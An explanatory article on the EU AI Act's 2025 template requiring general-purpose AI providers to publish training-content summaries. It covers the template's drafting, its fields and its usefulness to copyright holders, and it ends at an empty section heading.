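# The EU template for public summaries of the content used to train general-purpose AI models

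## The duty to publish a summary, and how the template was drafted

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued the Template for the Public Summary of Training Content on 24 July 2025 under the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI. The template covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as a component of many products, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must complete the template and publish the resulting summary, so that outsiders can learn in outline what text, images, audio and video were used to train the model.

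Before the Act, AI companies had been disclosing less and less about their training data. The think tank Open Future noted in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) that OpenAI published the composition of the data used to train GPT-3, the model behind ChatGPT's early success, but nothing comparable for its successor, GPT-4. Competition was one motive. In *Sufficiently detailed?*, a policy brief for Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as an example of a company admitting this.

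This silence made it harder for rightsholders, the owners of copyright or a related right, such as authors, publishers and record companies, to get details when they suspected unauthorised use. In *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, written for the French copyright council CSPLA, Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) reported evidence that providers respond to requests for details by telling the rightsholder to first name the content and the sources from which the provider allegedly took it. Few rightsholders can do that without seeing the training data.

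### The wording of the AI Act

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" the model, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. According to Warso and colleagues, the provision originated in European Parliament amendments responding to the concerns of organisations of authors and other rightsholders. *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (Open Future, 2024) notes that legislators then widened it into a general transparency duty.

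The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed". The closest guidance is in Recital 107, a numbered paragraph of the preamble, where EU legislators explain their aims. A recital helps courts interpret an article but creates no duty of its own. Under Recital 107, the summary should help parties with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", to exercise and enforce their rights under EU law, which is a reason for detail. But the summary should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take due account of trade secrets, and the template should be simple enough for a provider to answer in narrative form. As an example, the legislators suggest listing the main data collections, such as large databases or archives, and giving a narrative explanation of the other sources. A photographer whose pictures are on a small website would learn little from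 such a list. A list of every web page would show whether that site was used, but it could run to billions of lines.

Under Recital 108, the AI Office should check whether providers have met their duties, but should not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright compliance. Both sides later used that phrase.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but they must still publish the summary. Recital 104 explains that releasing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the 34-paragraph guidance that accompanies the template, confirms that the duty applies to these providers.

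### The copyright rules behind the duty

Copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital text and data to find such things as patterns, trends and correlations. Under Article 4 of the Directive anyone may copy works for this purpose, including for profit, on two conditions: the person must have lawful access to the work, and the rightsholder must not have reserved the right to mine it. This reservation, under Article 4(3), is the opt-out. Once a rightsholder has opted out, a developer needs permission again and may have to pay for it. (A separate exception in Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightsholders cannot opt out of that one.)

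For works online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the parts of the site that crawlers should not visit. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content. Because robots.txt applies to a website and not to a work, a novelist can't use it to protect copies of a novel that someone else has posted elsewhere. Bensamoun and colleagues added that some crawler operators deliberately ignore the file. The law on what counts as machine-readable was also unsettled when they wrote. In September 2024, a Hamburg court leaned towards accepting an opt-out written in ordinary language.

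Some rightsholders deny that the exception covers training AI models at all, because legislators wrote it before generative AI became widespread. The AI Act suggests that it does. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3), which would make little sense if the exception had no bearing on training. Providers have this duty wherever they trained the model. However, they do not have to publish the policy, so a rightsholder who wants to know whether a provider met the two conditions of the exception has to rely on the summary.

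The Code of Practice is a third instrument, and it is voluntary. By signing it, providers can show that they meet their duties under the Act, including the duty to have a copyright policy. The EU published it on 10 July 2025, two weeks before the template, and two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright, as Jackson reported in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025). It includes a request that companies not train on pirated material, according to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Meta declined to sign, while Anthropic and OpenAI said they would, Music Business Worldwide reported in *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission treats the template as mandatory whether or not a provider signs the code.

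### From consultation to adoption

The AI Office opened a consultation on general-purpose AI on 30 July 2024, covering both the Code and the template, with an initial deadline of 10 September. Euronews (2024) reported that ten trade associations objected that six weeks during the summer recess was too little time and asked for at least two more weeks. The Office closed the consultation on 18 September, having received over 430 responses.

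On 17 January 2025 the Office presented its preliminary approach to the working group on transparency and copyright that was helping to draft the Code. The slides, *Template for summary of training data* (European AI Office, 2025), already had the same three parts as the final form: general information, a list of data sources, and some aspects of data processing. They also included the phrase "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe", with which the Office hoped to reconcile the two halves of Recital 107. Members of the group had two weeks to reply in no more than 500 words.

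The Commission took into account comments from 111 stakeholders, including providers, business associations, rightsholders' organisations, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. It also discussed the draft with a subgroup of the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and with a working group of two European Parliament committees. The Office had planned to finish by the end of June, but the Commission adopted the template on 24 July, nine days before the duty to publish took effect for new models.

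### What each side asked for

The slides of January 2025 also summarised the consultation, in which the parties were far apart. Industry opposed disclosing individual works, web addresses, the exact proportions of the training mix or how developers process their data. The European AI Office grouped rightsholders and non-governmental organisations under one heading and recorded their demand as "work-by-work disclosure of all sources". Their positions differed slightly, however, as the most developed proposal from civil society would have required less disclosure.

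Warso and colleagues attached a blueprint for the template to their brief in June 2024, a year before the template existed. It described training data at the level of datasets and websites. Warso, Gahntz and Keller's revised *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024), published that September, would have a provider list every dataset, with its size and share of the total training data. For scraped material, the provider would name its crawlers, explain how it chose which links to follow, and give a weighted list of the top 5 percent or 100,000 internet domains for each modality (each kind of data, such as text or images). It would also state the source and licence of licensed content, and describe how it had filtered the data and with what effect. The last two items went well beyond what copyright holders need to recognise their own works. Warso, Gahntz and Keller wanted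 the summary to serve researchers and privacy advocates too.

Yacine Jernite, who had advised on the blueprint, argued on the AI platform Hugging Face that a list of domains would reveal a lot, with little downside for developers. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* reports that in FineWeb, a public dataset from 2024 with pages from 4 million domains, the top 1,000 domains account for 13% of the pages and the top 10,000 for 28%. These figures support the claim that a short list shows what sort of text a developer favoured. Such a list is less useful to the owner of a small site, since 72% of the pages came from outside the top 10,000.

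In December 2024, Bensamoun and colleagues made a more demanding proposal to address that owner's problem. They wanted providers to list the web addresses from which they had harvested content, with dates, unless the material was in the public domain or under a free licence. They argued that the summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, which rightsholders cannot do without knowing whether a provider used their work. The summary must therefore be detailed enough to serve that purpose, with trade secrets as the only limit. On this reading, the word "summary" allows a provider to leave out techniques, such as filtering, but not content. They read the main datasets in Recital 107 as only an example, and Recital 108 as limiting what the AI Office has to check, not what a provider has to disclose. They concluded that the law does not exclude a list of protected works.

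The French proposal also used the terms "ingredients" and "recipe", about six weeks before the AI Office did, but with a different meaning. Its ingredients were individual items of content, while those in the Office's draft were mostly datasets and the most heavily scraped domains. The proposal acknowledged a drawback. Because the list would show material before filtering, it would include some content that the provider never used for training, and the provider would have to prove this if a rightsholder complained. On licensed content, the proposal asked for less than the blueprint did. It would let a provider keep the names of its licensing partners secret as long as it disclosed that agreements existed.

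Developers and their associations started from the other half of Recital 107. In its position paper *Copyright and AI* (2024), the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE accepted that the duty should help copyright holders find out whether developers had used their content. But it wanted providers to list only the main datasets and describe other sources in narrative form, with nothing about filtering or confidential licences. A publisher probably could not learn from a general description of scraped websites whether its site was among them.

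CCIA, a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, published a rival template three days before the AI Office presented its own. CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025) proposed that companies disclose the types of data they used, such as podcasts and books, the main sources, and how they selected the data. Its first principle was that transparency must not compromise model safety, trade secrets or confidential business information. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that some information, such as collection dates for earlier models, was technically infeasible to supply. EARE, an alliance that advocated for research organisations, feared that a complex form would burden those organisations and small companies most, and that start-ups would struggle to raise money if they had to reveal trade secrets.

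Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Open Future argued that a dataset anyone can download is not secret, and that even a real trade secret may have to yield to the public interest, since the Directive allows for laws that compel disclosure. The first argument is persuasive for individual public datasets but weaker for a whole collection, because the Directive's definition also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components. A developer could use only public sources and still have a trade secret in which ones it chose and in what proportions.

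The Commission's final position roughly followed that approach. It asked for the names of large public datasets and a list of top domains, but not for the exact mix. It agreed with the developers on individual works, writing in the Notice that requiring details of specific works would go beyond the Act, which calls for only a "summary". Bensamoun and colleagues had called this literal reading futile.

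### The interests the summary serves

The Commission took a broad view of the summary's purposes, close to the one in the blueprint. In the Notice, it set out five groups of interests. The first is intellectual property. Rightsholders need information about training content to protect their property and to have an effective remedy in court. The summary may also help people exercise their data protection rights, by showing in one place what a provider scraped from the internet and what it collected from its own users. The Commission includes consumer rights in the same group.

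The third interest is non-discrimination and cultural and linguistic diversity. The summary is expected to help companies that build products on someone else's model, which can compensate if they see that the data covers some languages or populations poorly. The fourth interest is research, since researchers could use the summary to assess a model's limitations and the risks that come from its data. The last interest is competition. A company might learn from a summary that a provider had trained its model on the outputs of another model, a practice called distillation, and users might learn that a provider had trained on data from its other services.

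The five do not carry equal weight in the text. The European Commission writes that transparency "should" help rightsholders, but that it "may" help in the other four cases. Copyright holders are also the only group that Recital 107 names.

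## What a provider must disclose, field by field

The template is a six-page form in three parts. Most fields need only a tick or a few sentences, and a handful require names or figures. The European Commission treats these answers as a minimum, and most parts of the form have an optional box for adding more.

Exempla, an invented company used here to show how the rules work, has trained a language model on 8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Of these, 5 trillion came from public datasets, 2.9 trillion from web pages that its own crawler copied from 2 million internet domains, and 100 billion from newspaper archives it licensed.

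### What counts as training

The summary must cover the data used at every stage of training, whether or not copyright protects it. These stages include pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data, and later stages, in which developers fine-tune the model on smaller datasets and adjust its behaviour.

Because Article 53 mentions only training, the European Commission does not require providers to report material that a model receives while in use, unless the model also learns from it. For example, many chatbots answer questions about current events by searching the web and passing the articles they find to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The Commission concedes in a footnote that such material may significantly influence the output and so matter to rights holders, but it lets providers decide whether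 to disclose it.

### Part 1: general information

At the top of the form, the provider enters the version of the summary, the date of the last update and links to earlier versions. It then gives its name and contact details and, if it is established outside the EU, those of its authorised representative. It also identifies each model the summary covers, the date that model went on the EU market, and any existing general-purpose AI model that the provider modified to make it.

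For each modality in the data, the provider picks one of three size bands, based on an estimate of how much data remained after pre-processing, such as filtering.

| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
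| Audio, and separately video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, so Exempla, which used 8 trillion tokens, ticks the same box as a company that used 2 billion. The middle bands for images and recordings are narrower, spanning factors of 1,000 and 100. In its January 2025 draft, the European AI Office had wanted an overall figure for each modality, given in tokens or bytes, images, or minutes.

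Warso and Gahntz pointed out in Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025) that a token count means little unless the provider describes its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, because different tokenizers produce different counts for the same text. The final form makes this description optional. Its bands are so wide that the choice of tokenizer matters only for totals close to a boundary.

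The provider also describes the types of content in each modality, such as fiction, press publications or source code. The draft template would instead have had providers tick boxes on a fixed list, which would have made summaries easier to compare. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded some of the first summaries and reported that the narrative fields were hard to assess consistently because providers answered in such different forms.

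In the remaining fields of this part, the provider states the latest month in which it obtained training data and whether it continues to train the model on newer data. It also describes the languages covered, focusing on the official languages of the EU. It needs to describe other characteristics, such as the regional or demographic make-up of the data, only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

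### Part 2: the sources of the data

The second part is the longest and covers six categories of source, one of which has separate fields for licensed content and for other private datasets. How much a provider must disclose depends on the category, mainly because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What may stay undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
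| Public datasets | Modalities; name and link for each "large" dataset; general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets; size of each dataset |
| Content licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences; modalities | Licensors, works, amounts and terms |
| Other private datasets | Whether it has any; modalities; names of the main ones if publicly known; general description of the others | Names that are not publicly known; suppliers; amounts |
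| Crawled and scraped websites | Names, purposes and behaviour of crawlers; collection period; types of content and website; modalities; top 10% of domains (fewer for small companies) | All other domains; individual pages and works; amount from each domain |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its AI models or data from its other services; general description of those services; modalities | Amounts; any personal information |
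| Synthetic data | Modalities; names of the models on the market that generated it; information about any other models that did | Amounts |
| Other sources | Narrative description | Titles of works; amounts |

No row of the table includes a total. In the final template, the only sizes a provider has to give are the bands in the first part, which combine all sources. The European AI Office's draft would have required the overall size of the data from each source, broken down by modality. Readers of Exempla's summary would then have learned that crawled pages made up 36% of its text and licensed newspapers just over 1%.

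#### Public datasets and the 3% rule

For this form, a public dataset is one that a third party compiled and that anyone can download for free, whole or in predefined chunks. The European Commission adds that the works in it may still be subject to licences or conditions of use. As worded, the definition would even cover a pirated collection of books that anyone can download.

A dataset is "large" if it exceeds 3% of all the public data that the provider used in any one modality. For Exempla, the threshold is 3% of 5 trillion tokens, or 150 billion. Exempla must name and link to a collection of scientific papers with 200 billion tokens, but it can cover one with 100 billion in a general description. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 100%, no provider has to name more than 33 datasets for text. If Exempla had used fifty datasets of 100 billion tokens each, every one would be 2% of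 the total, and it would not have to name any. The threshold rises with the amount of data, so a provider with only 100 billion tokens of public text has to name any dataset above 3 billion.

The draft had set the threshold at 5% of the overall data in the category, which for Exempla would have meant 250 billion tokens. Open Future objected that a provider could avoid the threshold by splitting a large dataset by language or country domain. It also warned that with a single threshold for all modalities, text would be underreported because it takes up less space than images or video. The Commission's final version lowers the threshold, applies it to each modality separately and forbids such splitting. However, size is measured after pre-processing, which leaves a gap. If Exempla downloaded a dataset of a trillion tokens and kept 100 billion after filtering, it would not have to name the dataset.

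Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is the most important borderline case because its pages come from websites but a third party has compiled them for download. A provider reports a snapshot of Common Crawl as a public dataset. The field for domain names covers only websites that the provider crawled itself or that someone crawled on its behalf. A provider that took all its web pages from Common Crawl therefore lists no domains, while Exempla, which may have trained on many of the same pages, has to list thousands. Anyone can look up which sites are in a snapshot, but a provider that used only part of it only has to explain its general approach to selecting that part, so the owner of a site in the snapshot would not know whether the provider kept the site's pages.

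#### Licensed and other private data

Exempla ticks "yes" and "text" for its newspaper archives. It does not have to name the newspapers or say how much they supplied. The same applies to any commercial licence from rightsholders or their representatives, including collective management organisations, which license works on behalf of many authors or musicians.

Providers may also obtain private datasets from others, such as data intermediaries, without a commercial licence from the rightsholders. A provider has to name the main ones only "if publicly known", and the European Commission does not specify whether the public must know of the dataset or of the provider's use of it. For the rest, a general description is enough, but it should indicate whether the data includes personal data or copyright-protected content. The stricter draft would have required a list of all private datasets from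 such third parties that exceeded 5% of the category, with a description and the period of collection.

#### Crawled websites and the list of domains

Providers that crawl the web must disclose more about crawled data than about data from any other source. Exempla must name its crawler, explain the crawler's purpose and describe how it handles paywalls, passwords and robots.txt files. Exempla must also give the first and last month of collection and describe the kinds of websites crawled, such as news sites, forums or government portals.

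Exempla must then list the top 10% of the domains it scraped and used for training, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. With 2 million such domains, the list has 200,000 entries, and Exempla can supply it as a downloadable file. A domain here means a name in the form "example.com", so a blog hosted on a large platform may appear only under the platform's name.

Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, list the top 5% of the domains they scraped or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. If Exempla were such a company, 5% would be 100,000 domains, so it would list only 1,000, or 0.05% of the total. The 1,000 cap applies to any such company that scraped more than 20,000 domains. One that scraped 10,000 would list 500.

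The draft had the same figures for small companies, but it excluded those whose models pose systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, from using the shorter list. The Commission dropped that exception. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to extend several of the Act's concessions for small companies to "small mid-caps", the next size up. *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) lists extensions for matters such as technical documentation, quality management and penalties, but not for the shorter list of domains.

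The law firm WilmerHale noted in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that the Commission had not said whether to measure content for the 10% rule by file size, number of tokens or something else. The choice affects the ranking, because a photograph can take up more storage than a long article. If Exempla had also scraped images, a ranking by file size would favour photo sites, and many text-heavy sites would drop off the list.

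It is also unclear whether a provider should rank domains separately for each modality or all together. The draft clearly called for a separate 10% for each modality, whereas the final form calls for a single 10%, chosen "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, warned that such vague wording could encourage companies to limit what they disclose, and reported that the Commission was preparing further guidance. If 1.9 million of Exempla's domains had yielded text and 300,000 had yielded images, with some yielding both, separate rankings would produce lists of 190,000 and 30,000 domains. Together these would name about as many domains as a single list of 200,000, but they would guarantee the leading image sites a place.

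#### User data, synthetic data and everything else

User data includes what people type into a chatbot and what they post or send through the provider's other services, such as email or social media. For each type, the provider answers yes or no on whether it was used for training, and it describes the other services in general terms. It does not have to report data that business customers supply to fine-tune a model for their own purposes.

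The synthetic data category covers training on another AI model's outputs. Examples include distillation and using an AI model's feedback to adjust the behaviour of the model being trained. If Exempla had trained its model on a million answers from a competitor's chatbot, it would have to name the model that produced them and link to that model's summary, if one exists. It would not have to report using AI to clean its data or write image captions.

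The rules are stricter when the models that generate training data are not on the market, including the provider's own internal models. The provider may have to describe those models' training data, as far as it knows. Otherwise it could train an internal model on scraped novels, have that model write new text, and train the public model on this text alone, and the novels would not appear in the summary. The European Commission cites preventing such circumvention as one reason for the field. The January draft required only the name of the generating model and the size of the data.

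Any remaining data goes into a residual category, which requires only a narrative description. This category includes data from offline sources, material the provider digitised itself, and examples it paid people to write or label. A company that bought and scanned printed books would report them here, without having to list any titles.

### Part 3: opt-outs and illegal content

In the last part, the provider states whether it has signed the Code of Practice and describes how it respected opt-outs from the text and data mining exception. It must name the opt-out protocols it honoured, such as robots.txt. If it obtained a dataset from someone else, it can describe the measures the supplier took.

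The European AI Office had planned two fields on opt-outs, one for measures during collection and another for finding and removing opted-out content afterwards. Only one remains, and it concerns measures "before and during data collection". If a publisher opted out a month after Exempla's crawler visited its site, but before training began, it is unclear whether Exempla would have to say what it did with the pages.

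The provider must also describe in general terms how it kept illegal content out of the data or removed it, for example with keyword filters or lists of blocked sites. The Commission mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of works protected by intellectual property rights. In the draft, this field covered "unwanted" content, and each provider was to explain what it considered unwanted. Open Future objected that this left too much to the provider's discretion, and also asked for information about anonymisation and other privacy measures. The Commission then limited the field to content that is illegal under EU law, which set a common standard but narrowed the field. A provider does not have to explain how it filtered out lawful material it considered offensive or of poor quality, and the form has no required field for anonymisation.

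### Where and when to publish the summary

The provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template, the summary should appear in a clearly visible place on the provider's official website and alongside the model on every public channel where the provider distributes it. For example, a provider that distributes its model through Hugging Face should post the summary on both its own website and the model's Hugging Face page.

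There is no central register of the summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues had to look for them through search engines, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports, and could not rule out having missed some. They recommended that the AI Office host all summaries on a single portal.

A provider that trains its model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a "materially significant" change. As WilmerHale pointed out, the Commission has not defined how much further training triggers an update. Several models can share a summary if their answers would be identical. If the answers differ but the models derive from one already on the market, each new summary needs only to cover the additional data and link to the original summary.

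The European Commission counts every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the versions have different product names. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. A version released later can have the same deadline if it comes from the same pre-training run as an older model. For these older models, a provider may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but it has to state and justify them.

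### Models that another company has modified

Most companies that adapt someone else's model do not have to publish anything, because they become providers only if they change the model significantly. As a guide, the European Commission counts a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If training Exempla's model took 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a company would become a provider if its fine-tuning took more than 10²⁴.

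A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. For models without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, about 30 times lower than the threshold in Exempla's case. Even so, the Commission expects few modifications to qualify for now. A company could fine-tune Exempla's model on thousands of copyrighted novels without reaching the threshold, and it would not have to publish a summary of them.

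A company that becomes a provider by modifying an existing model reports only the data it added and names the model it started from. The European Commission limited the duty in this way to support innovation, according to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. The limit is also practical, because a company that downloads a model often knows no more about the original training data than the public does.

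A reader needs both the new summary and the original model's summary for a full account of the training content, but the form requires a link to the original's summary only "where available". Blankvoort and colleagues had this problem with Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a modified version of an earlier model for which they had no details. They assumed the earlier model was old enough to qualify for the later deadline but were unsure what the law requires in such a case. They suggested adding a field for providers to link to the original model's summary or justify its absence.

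## Whether the summary is detailed enough for copyright holders

The argument that the summary helps rightsholders enforce their rights has three premises: a rightsholder can tell from the summary that the provider probably used a particular work, this evidence helps the rightsholder bring a legal claim, and the use was unlawful, for instance because the provider ignored an opt-out.

Whether the summary is detailed enough depends on the rightsholder. Suppose Exempla had also trained on images and music. A newspaper finds its website among the 200,000 domains on Exempla's list, and a novelist has a book in a public dataset that Exempla names. A photographer's pictures are on a small website that is not on the list, and a record company has licensed its recordings to Exempla.

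### Evidence that the provider used a work

The newspaper learns the most. Providers list only domains whose content they used for training, so Exempla has admitted using something from the site. The list doesn't show which articles Exempla used, or how many. But Exempla also has to name its crawler and the months in which it collected data, so if the newspaper has kept its server logs, it can look up which pages the crawler fetched. The logs would prove that Exempla copied those pages, but not that it trained on them, since it may have filtered some out later.

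All this assumes that the provider lists domains. The domain field in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contains only a description of the kinds of site, and a newspaper would learn almost nothing from it.

The novelist has to search the dataset, which Exempla must normally link to, by downloading it and looking for the title or a distinctive sentence. A match makes it likely that Exempla used the book, but not certain, because Exempla may have used only part of the dataset. The search is manageable in a collection of books but much harder in Common Crawl, the only dataset that OpenAI names, because a copy of the novel could be on any of billions of pages.

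A photographer whose site is not on the list can't tell whether Exempla's crawler never visited it or whether it is one of the 1.8 million domains that Exempla scraped but didn't have to list. A photographer who posts on a large platform is hardly better off, because even if the platform is listed, they can't tell whether Exempla scraped any particular picture.

There is an economic case for leaving small sites off the list. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, argues that negotiating with millions of small publishers could cost more than the licences are worth, and that the short list lets developers avoid those negotiations. But a photographer who has opted out may not want a licence, and the cost of negotiating one is no reason to withhold information about whether the provider respected the opt-out.

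The European Commission says it requires little detail about licensed content because the rightsholders are parties to the agreements, so a record company, for example, already knows that Exempla has its recordings. That reason is less convincing for a songwriter whose work a collective management organisation has licensed along with thousands of others.

The template's tick boxes can give copyright holders some indication of whether a provider used recordings without a commercial licence. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) reports more than a million hours of audio but ticks only text and images for commercial licences. If that audio includes commercially released music, xAI apparently used it without such a licence.

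### Using the evidence to start a claim

In a copyright case, the rightsholder normally has to prove that the provider used the work. The duty to publish a summary does not shift the burden of proof to the provider.

Rightsholders cannot expect the AI Office to find proof that a provider used their work, because the European Commission states that the Office will not check whether a provider used specific content. The Office can check whether the provider has filled in the template correctly, request corrections and impose fines. For example, it could order Exempla to supply a missing list of domains, but it would not investigate for the novelist whether Exempla had trained on a particular book. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act also gives individuals no explicit right to sue, so rightsholders have to rely on copyright law.

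The Commission suggests resolving disputes through mediation or the courts, and refers to Article 8 of the EU's 2004 Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement Directive. Under this article, a court hearing an infringement case can order the infringer to disclose the origin and distribution networks of the infringing goods or services if the claimant's request is justified and proportionate. This wording fits counterfeit goods better than training datasets, and it is uncertain how much a court would order an AI developer to reveal.

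Article 6 of the same directive may be more useful. It allows a court to order a party to produce specified evidence under its control if the other side has presented "reasonably available evidence" for its claim. The newspaper could present the domain list and its server logs, and the novelist could present the copy found in the dataset. The photographer has no such evidence, and a court would want some before ordering Exempla to produce more. The record company gains little from the summary because it has its contract, which may include a right to audit.

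For rightsholders in the photographer's position, the Commission recommends that providers say, on request, whether they scraped and used protected works from a domain that is not on the list. A provider that expects a lawsuit has an obvious reason not to answer, and the recommendation is voluntary, with no deadline for a reply and no penalty for refusing.

The recommendation also covers only works that rightsholders themselves made available on a domain, which would include the photographer's site but not a pirate site that had posted the novel. It refers to content that the provider scraped, so a provider that got the photographer's pages from Common Crawl could argue that the recommendation does not apply.

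The Commission did not go further because, in its view, a work-by-work list would exceed what the Act calls a "summary". This is a fair objection to publishing billions of entries, but a weaker one to requiring providers to answer a question about one website, which would not lengthen the summary. Such a requirement might need a change in the law, since Article 53(1)(d) covers only what providers publish.

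### Whether the use was unlawful

The text and data mining exception may have allowed Exempla to use the work without asking. The exception applies only if the provider had lawful access to the work and the rightsholder had not opted out. The European Commission expects rightsholders to be able to use the summary to assess how far a provider respected these conditions.

The newspaper can compare the date it opted out with the collection period, but providers give only the first and last month, and the period can be very long. OpenAI gives approximately March 2013 to May 2026. A newspaper that blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2023 could not tell from this whether OpenAI had copied its articles before or after the block. Server logs would help again. If Exempla wrote that its crawler obeys robots.txt, and the logs showed the crawler fetching pages that the file disallowed, the newspaper would have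 a strong case.

Lawful access is the more promising issue for the novelist. If the dataset contains a pirated copy, the novelist can argue that the exception never applied, whether or not anyone had opted out. The dataset's name helps because its documentation may show where the books came from. A provider may know little more than that itself. Hugging Face trained its SmolLM3 model entirely on public datasets and reported that the curators of those datasets had handled opt-outs differently.

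The photographer can at least see which opt-out protocols Exempla honours. If the site reserves its rights only in its written terms of use and Exempla's crawler checks only robots.txt, Exempla would probably have missed the reservation. The photographer still would not know whether the crawler had visited, or whether a court would accept an opt-out in that form. Any dispute the record company had would be about whether Exempla went beyond the licence, for example by training a second model on the recordings. The summary does not include the licence's terms or the amounts.

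Even clear evidence that a provider ignored an opt-out may not decide a case. A case on how to interpret the exception (C-250/25) was pending before the EU's Court of Justice when the European Commission published its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Providers may also argue that they copied the works outside the EU, where other copyright rules apply, and the template has no field for where training took place.

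### Reactions to the final template

Organisations representing newspapers, writers, picture agencies and record companies all signed the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), even though the template helps a newspaper much more than a photographer. IFPI, the recording industry's global federation, published the statement six days after the template. The 40 signatories rejected any claim that the template would deliver "sufficient" transparency about the majority of the protected works used in training. They said the Commission had largely ignored their feedback, to the sole benefit of AI companies, and called on it to revisit the template, the Code of Practice and the accompanying guidelines. The statement does not specify which fields the signatories would change, so it is better evidence of their discontent than of what they would consider sufficient.

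Developers commented mainly on the Act and the Code. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could chill the development of AI models in Europe, Euronews reported, but Google signed the Code. xAI called the Code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

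The industry appears to have found the template tolerable. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made eight recommendations for easing the AI Act, and none of them concerns the training summary. This is weak evidence, because the proposal that the trade association was responding to dealt mostly with other parts of the Act. Bruegel argued that vague wording had reassured developers by leaving the AI Office plenty of room for interpretation. The louder complaints about burden came later and concerned a different proposal. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reported warnings that the stricter safeguards sought by the European Parliament could place crippling burdens on European companies.

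xAI has made the trade-secret argument in a US court. It sued over a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data in twelve categories. xAI argued that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and by compelling speech. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026 and that the company is appealing. The ruling weakens the view that even a general summary reveals too much. It has little bearing on whether a list of 200,000 domains would do so, because California does not require such a list and the case concerns US constitutional law.

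Shen and colleagues argue that a developer that discloses fully under California's law raises its risk of copyright litigation, and so may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. California's penalties are at most $2,500 per violation. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which makes breaking the law less attractive there. Developers' fear of lawsuits is also evidence against the rightsholders' most pessimistic view of the template, that a completed list of domains would be useless to them, because a useless list would not expose developers to new claims.

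Open Future, which helped write the blueprint for the template, took a position between the two camps. In its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso welcomed the framework because the template covers every stage of training, its categories of data source follow the blueprint, and the Commission recognised interests beyond copyright. But Warso considered much of the detail "watered down", with broad size ranges instead of exact sizes and very little about licensed data. Warso blamed strong industry lobbying for this.

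Warso's sharpest criticism was of the fields on data processing, where a company could technically comply by writing that it had used appropriate state-of-the-art filtering. Warso was thinking mostly of researchers studying bias and individuals worried about their social media posts. For copyright holders, the more important complaint was that the rule for ranking domains is unclear. If a provider trained mainly on text, the rule could leave a mid-sized photo agency out of the summary, along with individual photographers.

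### What the European Parliament asked for in 2026

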